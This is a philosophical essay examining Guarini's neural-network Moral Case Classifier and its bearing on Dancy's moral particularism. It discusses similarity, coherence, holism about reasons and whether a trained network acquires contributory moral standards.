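The ordinary distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people's comparisons often are not. Gentner describes a finding by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people think Nepal is more similar to China than China is to Nepal. Guarini points out that calling a butcher a surgeon is very different from calling a surgeon a butcher. Direction also matters in ethics. Thomson argues from the violinist to abortion, and arguing from the wrongness of abortion to a duty to stay connected to the violinist would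 be a different argument.

One of Guarini's two replies is that distance need not explain direction, because direction depends on which case the people arguing already agree on. This is convincing for arguments between people, but it doesn't explain Tversky's result, where nobody is arguing.

His other reply is that a state space may limit which directions of argument make sense. Suppose someone permits disconnecting from the violinist and condemns abortion after rape, but both cases lie nearer to the acts this person permits than to those they condemn. Their judgment of the abortion case then doesn't match its position, so they have some reason to argue from the violinist to abortion rather than the other way round. This could apply even to a person thinking alone. However, the uncertainty about case C also applies here, because a different measure of distance might remove the mismatch or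 place it elsewhere.

### Reasons below the surface

Guarini distinguishes two "spaces of reasons". Implicit reasons are the considerations that affect quick, unreflective classification, and he offers the MCC as a crude model of how they work. Explicit reasons, which the MCC lacks, are the ones people put into words and argue about.

People sometimes state what they take to be their reasons for a judgement and then meet an example that shows they were mistaken. Guarini thinks this is why the violinist argument surprises many opponents of abortion. Their quick judgements depend on considerations that their stated views leave out. When they notice the likeness between the violinist case and abortion, they have an intuition but not yet an argument.

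### How many cases must fit together?

Opinions cohere when they fit together. Suppose a person would permit the violinist to die but forbid abortion after rape, and thinks the two cases are alike in every way that matters. These opinions fit together badly, though they don't contradict each other. Guarini asks people in this position either to treat the cases alike or to point to a difference that justifies treating them differently. He calls this procedural coherence. Two people can both meet this requirement and still disagree, if one thinks the similarities matter more and the other thinks the differences do.

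This form of coherence is local, since it concerns only the few cases under discussion. Global coherence covers all of a person's cases and verdicts, or even all their beliefs and goals. The philosopher Paul Thagard had proposed that good moral reasoning maximises global coherence. In his model, beliefs that support each other tend to be accepted or rejected together, while accepting one of two conflicting beliefs tends to mean rejecting the other. A network settles on the set of beliefs that satisfies as many of these constraints as possible.

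Guarini (2003), in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, objected that people have no "argumentative access" to global coherence. They can't work out how coherent their beliefs are as a whole, so they can't use the result as a premise. Bailey (2003), in *Commentary on Guarini*, answered that a belief might be justified by its place in a coherent set even if the believer can't tell that it is. That is a fair reply about justification, but it doesn't give people an argument to offer someone who disagrees with them.

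Guarini later quantified the difficulty of checking whether similarity judgments are consistent. For 100 cases, there are 100³, or a million, statements of the form "*X*₁ is more similar to *X*₂ than it is to *X*₃". Checking their consistency by working through every combination of true and false would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Even 100 statements would require 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, and the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old.

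The problem is easier for a computer than these figures suggest, because much faster methods exist. These comparisons conflict only if they form a circle, for instance if *A* is more like *B* than like *C*, more like *C* than like *D*, and more like *D* than like *B*, and a computer can quickly search a million comparisons for circles. Other parts of coherence, beyond consistency, may be harder to compute. But Guarini's point about people doesn't depend on the larger number, since nobody can consciously think through a million comparisons by any method.

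Guarini still sees a use for coherence across several cases. Suppose two lawyers each cite a precedent very similar to the case at hand, but the precedents support opposite rulings. One lawyer might break the tie by showing that her position fits better with a range of earlier decisions. For this to count as an argument, the range must be surveyable, that is, small and simple enough for the court to consider. Any past case might be relevant, but that doesn't mean the court must consider them all.

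Guarini applies the same standard to machines. A computer might report that a set of verdicts is more coherent with one decision added than with the opposite decision. He doubts this would help someone unsure what to decide, even with exact scores. A machine may have much fuller access to its own state space than people have to theirs. But if it is meant to persuade people, it must give reasons they can survey, such as the important ways the disputed case resembles a settled one and why the apparent differences don't matter.

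## Does the network show that moral judgement needs principles?

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini argues that the MCC acquired something close to moral rules, although it looks like an example of such learning because nobody gave it any. On his reading, training left contributory standards implicit in the weights. Killing regularly counts against permissibility and self-defence regularly counts for it, although neither standard is written out in the program. The standards would become explicit if another system extracted this information and reasoned with it.

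### Which way does each feature count?

The network classifies as impermissible all the cases in which Jill kills Jack and freedom from an imposed burden results. (One passage of the 2013 paper gives the verdict as permissible, which contradicts the outputs Guarini reports elsewhere in it.) The killing may count in favour of the act and the freedom against it. Or the killing may count against the act and outweigh the freedom, which counts in favour. Or the combination may count against the act as a unit, with neither part contributing anything of its own.

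To decide between these explanations, Guarini tested the features separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, so killing does not seem to count in favour of an act. To test freedom from a burden without the killing, he replaced the action with a blank, a vector that the network had never received in training. The case then read "Jill _____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the network classified it as permissible. Guarini concludes that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in favour.

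The blank-action test needs a control. An unfamiliar vector still affects the hidden units, and the network might tend to output "permissible" whenever it receives one. Running "Jill _____ Jack" without the consequence would check for this. If the network also classified that case as permissible, the original result would be poor evidence about freedom from a burden. Trying several different blanks would also help.

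Guarini finds further evidence in the state space. Killing and freedom from a burden tend to move cases in opposite directions along the first component. Features also add up on the fifth component, where permissible cases that combine freedom from a burden with saving many innocent lives score higher than those with only one of these features. The same is true of self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering. Guarini thinks this regularity would be hard to explain if only whole combinations of features mattered. It would also be hard to explain why case C, the killing that lies nearer the permissible cases by Mahalanobis distance, is not closer to killings for money or revenge. If the explanation is that freedom from a burden moves C away from those killings, then that freedom makes its own contribution.

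Guarini argues that the result does not simply reflect how often each combination occurred. Freedom from a burden occurs with killing exactly as often as with allowing to die (4 training cases and 33 testing cases each), and so equally often in impermissible and permissible cases. This rules out the simplest explanation from frequency. However, only the training cases affect the weights, and with so few of each kind, the other motives and consequences in those eight cases could still have favoured one side.

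### What can change the force of a reason?

Dancy could accept that killing counts against an act in all these cases. His central claim, holism about reasons, is that a feature that counts one way in one case may count the other way in another, or not at all. In his encyclopedia entry on particularism, Dancy illustrates this with a reason for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have swallowed a drug that swaps red and blue in your vision, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue.

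Dancy thinks reasons for action vary in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that doesn't make it a better thing to do. He sees no reason why morality should be more regular than the rest of our thinking.

In *Problems for hard moral particularism*, Cecchini (2020) doubts that the rest of our thinking is so irregular. A star-shaped screw gives you a reason to use a star screwdriver, whether you are assembling a table or renovating a kitchen. But Dancy allows that some reasons may never vary, and denies only that morality depends on having enough of them.

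Both sides need terms for the ways the rest of a case can affect a reason. In the table below, the enabler example comes from Dancy and the others from Guarini.

| Term | Effect on a feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Allows it to count as a reason | Nobody forced you to make a promise, so the promise gives you a reason to act |
| Disabler | Stops it from counting | You cannot possibly keep the promise, so breaking it does not count against you |
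| Amplifier | Makes it count for more | A bank robber plans to kill the tellers even if they do not resist, which makes the killing worse |
| Attenuator | Makes it count for less | An army defending its country plans how to kill within the laws of war, which makes the killing less bad |

Planning is an amplifier in the robbery and an attenuator in the war. Guarini can accept this because his weak contributory standards fix only the direction in which a feature counts. He can even accept that the list of amplifiers and attenuators may be too long for anyone to state. Enablers and disablers matter more, since they determine whether the feature counts in that direction at all. If nobody could survey the list of enablers and disablers, "killing counts against an act" would mean only that it sometimes does. There might still be a true description of when it does, but people could not use it in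 their reasoning, so Guarini would not call it a standard.

Dancy objects to building such conditions into a principle. Suppose a generalist starts with "you promised" and adds "what you promised is not immoral" and "nobody forced you to promise". The promise is a reason to act, but the absence of force is not a further reason. Dancy concludes that the generalist ends up with a guarantee that the list contains a reason, and he asks why a reason should need a guarantee. Guarini accepts the distinction between reasons and the conditions that enable them, so he doesn't have to call the whole list a reason. But he still needs the list to be short if the standard is to guide anyone.

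The four terms may not be basic. In *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, Vorobej agrees with Dancy that premises play different roles in moral arguments, but analyses enablers, intensifiers (Guarini's amplifiers) and attenuators in terms of one simpler relation, in which one premise supplements another.

### Can a feature be judged in isolation?

One traditional way to find out how a feature counts is to imagine that it is the only relevant feature of the case. If an act would be wrong when killing is its only relevant feature, then killing must count against acts in general. Guarini's test of "Jack kills Jill" resembles this method.

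Dancy objects that the test is empty, because any feature would settle the matter if it were the only relevant one. Dropping the word "relevant" doesn't help, because no act can be kind and have no other features. Some features may also give us reasons only when other features do. Dancy's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each choose whether to betray the other. He says one prisoner has reasons only if the other does. He compares the isolation test to measuring a footballer's contribution to a win by asking what would have happened with nobody else on the field.

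Guarini agrees that the traditional test fails. If you set aside every other relevant feature, you also set aside the enablers and disablers, and without them you can't tell whether breaking a promise counts against an act. In his modified test, you set aside only the other contributors, the features that themselves count for or against the act. To assess killing, you ignore any lying or promise-breaking in the case but keep whatever enables or disables killing as a reason.

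The modified test works only if no contributor also enables or disables another. Otherwise, removing the other contributors would remove conditions the test is supposed to keep. Contributors may still amplify or attenuate one another. For example, self-defence may count in favour of an act and also make the killing count less heavily against it. Guarini accepts that this requirement restricts what can be a contributory standard, but thinks such standards remain useful.

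The restriction excludes cases like Dancy's prisoner example, where one reason depends on another, so the modified test can't show that such cases don't exist. Someone can use the test to identify a feature's direction only if they already have grounds for thinking that the other contributors don't change that direction.

### Three forms of holism

Guarini divides holism into three positions. One of them, "ultra holism", treats each case as an indivisible whole. On this view, killing to gain freedom is wrong as a unit, and it makes no sense to ask what the killing contributes. Guarini objects that cases could then not be more or less similar, because degrees of similarity depend on the features that cases share and the features that distinguish them. At best, every case would be equally similar to every other, and someone who had learned a thousand cases would have no basis for judging the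 next one.

An ultra holist could answer that cases can share ordinary facts even if those facts have no moral weight of their own. Two killings, for example, are similar because both are killings. Cases could then still be more or less similar, but the ultra holist would still have to explain which shared facts matter to the verdict.

Under "extreme holism", features can count in different directions within a case, but they have no tendency to count in either direction from one case to the next. Imagine a learner that has judged a killing for revenge and a lie that saved many lives, and now has to judge a killing that saves many lives. If it can't carry over anything about how killing or saving lives tends to count, its earlier judgements don't help. Guarini says such a learner would be a huge lookup table, with a separate entry for every case. If the learner does carry something over, it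 is using the tendencies that extreme holism rejects.

Dancy holds the third position, moderate holism, in which features have a default direction that other features can cancel or reverse. Guarini notes that Dancy adopted defaults partly because he recognised the problem of generalising to new cases.

Dancy also compares what a moral learner knows to knowing the word "and". In "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher", the word does not simply join two statements, yet competent speakers aren't confused. They have learned a range of uses with no common core. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that cruelty can make. This person knows from earlier cases what to look for in a new one, but those cases don't determine the answer. This explains how experience could help without principles, but not how the learner decides which of those differences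 cruelty makes in a particular case. Dancy concedes that the objection about learning is the hardest of the three he considers about the rationality of moral thought.

### The people in the cave

Guarini's argument against moderate holism concerns how Dancy identifies a default. Nothing needs explaining when a feature counts in its default direction, but if it doesn't count that way, something else in the case must explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pain. If a pain is not bad, something must make it an exception, but a pain that is bad needs no further explanation.

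Guarini tests this idea with three cases. In each, a large man is accidentally blocking the only way out of a cave, and many people are trapped behind him.

1. The only way to save everyone else is to kill him. They kill him and escape.
2. They can save everyone by wounding him gravely but not fatally. They do so and escape.
3. They ask him to exert himself a little. He moves, and everyone escapes uninjured.

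Suppose you are unsure whether the killing in case 1 is permissible. Someone might argue from case 2 to persuade you, but it would be almost perverse to argue from case 3. Guarini concludes that case 1 is morally more like case 2 than like case 3. This makes sense if killing and wounding count against the acts in cases 1 and 2, even though saving many lives outweighs them. But if saving lives disabled the killing as a reason against the act, nothing would count against the act in case 1, and it would be hard to explain how killing a man differs from asking him to move.

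When Guarini tells colleagues that killing can still count against an act that is permissible overall, they often ask him why. He answers by comparing the three cases. Killing therefore counts in its default direction but still needs an explanation, which it should not need under Dancy's test.

Dancy has a good reply. The colleagues want evidence that killing still counts against the act, and the comparison provides some, but it doesn't follow that some further fact in the cave makes killing count against it. Dancy's test is about whether there is such a fact, whereas the colleagues are asking what they have reason to believe. Killing can count against the act by default even if the colleagues find that hard to recognise.

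The cave cases also support only the claim that killing still counts against an action in this situation. Guarini acknowledges that moderate holism allows this. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can state, briefly enough to be usable, when a feature keeps counting for or against an action and when it stops. Guarini's contributory standards require such a statement, unlike Dancy's defaults.

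### Between principles and particulars

Guarini then asks what would follow if three things were true:

1. A mathematical description of a state space shows that some features have strong tendencies to count in particular directions.
2. Computational and empirical work shows that nobody could master the space without those tendencies.
3. Nobody can list in ordinary language, in surveyable form, all the conditions that affect them.

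The first two conditions would favour generalism, because moral competence would depend on general tendencies. The third would favour particularism, because people could not state those tendencies fully enough to use them as principles. Guarini thinks the truth would then lie between the stronger versions of the two views. Dancy could accept the third condition but would reject the second, because he denies that there is anything necessary about default tendencies.

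This possibility is easy to miss if we assume that every generality has to be a sentence. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini treats surveyable contributory standards as attempts to put into words the dimensions on which cases are similar. A state space might have more dimensions, and more complicated ones, than anyone can put into words.

Guarini says that his results do not establish the middle position, and that there is no reason to believe the three conditions hold even for the MCC. The MCC has only 18 phrases, so it is poorly suited to a search for conditions too numerous to list. The second condition is also much stronger than anything he tested, since he showed that one network has regular tendencies but did not show that a network without them would fail.

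Philosophers have argued for something like the second condition without using networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's argument that people can reliably judge new cases only if morality is sufficiently patterned, with finitely many possible reasons and conditions that affect them. They accept that a feature may count differently in different cases, provided the changes are regular. Dancy responds to attempts to combine holism with principles by arguing that any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that whether they would be accidents depends on what makes acts right or wrong.

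### Did Guarini put the principles there himself?

A more basic problem is that Guarini chose the verdicts used to train the network. If his verdicts treat killing as counting against an act and self-defence as counting in its favour, a network that learns them well will probably do the same. Subcase training makes this even more likely, because it shows how the verdict should change as each feature is added. The regular directions in the state space may therefore reflect regularities in the verdicts, and a particularist could say that Guarini has recovered the principles behind his own verdicts.

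Even a tiny network with hidden units can learn a feature that counts towards permissibility in some cases and against it in others. This matters because the regularities would be uninformative if the network's design forced every feature to count in a fixed direction. Suppose Jill is a nurse, and the only facts are whether Jack needs a drug (*a*) and whether she gives it to him (*b*), each coded as 1 if true and 0 if false. As in the MCC, the output should be 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

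| Jack needs the drug (*a*) | Jill gives it (*b*) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Giving the drug changes the verdict from permissible to impermissible if Jack doesn't need it, and from impermissible to permissible if he does. Jill acts wrongly when exactly one of the two facts is true, a pattern logicians call exclusive-or. The hidden unit *h*₁ is 1 when at least one fact is true, and *h*₂ is 1 only when both are. The output is 1 − 2*h*₁ + 2*h*₂, which gives the right answer in all four rows.

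A network without hidden units could not do this. Its verdict would depend on whether a weighted sum, *ua* + *vb* + *c*, was above or below zero. The first row requires *c* to be positive, and the two middle rows require *v* + *c* and *u* + *c* to be negative. Adding these two sums shows that *u* + *v* + 2*c* is negative. Since *c* is positive, *u* + *v* + *c* is also negative, but the last row requires it to be positive.

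The MCC has 24 hidden units, so its basic design does not rule out reversals. Its regular directions result from training, but they depend on the verdicts that Guarini supplied. With different verdicts, the same kind of network might have developed features that reverse, and Dancy could have cited it in support of his view.

The drug example does not prove Dancy right either, because a short rule covers it, namely that the drug should be given if and only if the patient needs it. Dancy needs reversals that no usable list of conditions could capture. A fairer experiment would train similar networks on several sets of verdicts, some regular and others with many reversals, and compare how well they judged new cases. If the networks did much worse as the number of reversals increased, Guarini would have some evidence for the second of his three conditions.

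Dancy originally suggested that networks might show how to learn without principles. One network that seems to have acquired contributory standards could not refute this, because other networks might learn without them. Guarini's result is a better answer to the stronger claim that a network must be free of principles because nobody programmed any into it.

Neither Dancy nor any other particularist appears to have published a reply to the 2013 argument. Alhambra (2023), in *A Particularist Approach to Arguments by Analogy*, defends the related view that an argument by analogy needs no universal principle covering both cases. Guarini could agree, since he too denies that an analogy needs a rule that guarantees its conclusion. He disagrees with Dancy about rules that specify only whether a feature counts for or against an action.

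### Is modelling a way of doing philosophy?

Some of Guarini's colleagues and referees objected that this work is not philosophy. They said that philosophers analyse concepts and norms, whereas a neural network can at most describe how some system works. Guarini replies that the dispute already includes claims about how minds work. Anyone who says that people can learn right from wrong without generalities is making an empirical claim, he says, and he credits Dancy with acknowledging this.

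Another worry is that philosophy based on a model will fail if the model fails. Guarini calls this "an honest way to stand or fall". Philosophers who look for necessary truths from an armchair are no safer, because some supposedly necessary truths have turned out to be neither necessary nor true. He does not want to replace conceptual analysis with modelling, and he suggests that vectors might lead to new logics for reasoning about similarity.

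This is a good defence of using models to study moral learning, but it addresses only part of the dispute over principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes principles that guide people's decisions from principles that explain why acts are right or wrong. A utilitarian, for example, may think an act is right because it produces the greatest total happiness, but advise people to follow simpler rules in daily life. A network might show that people can learn to judge well without consulting a principle, but that would not settle whether a principle explains why their judgements are correct.
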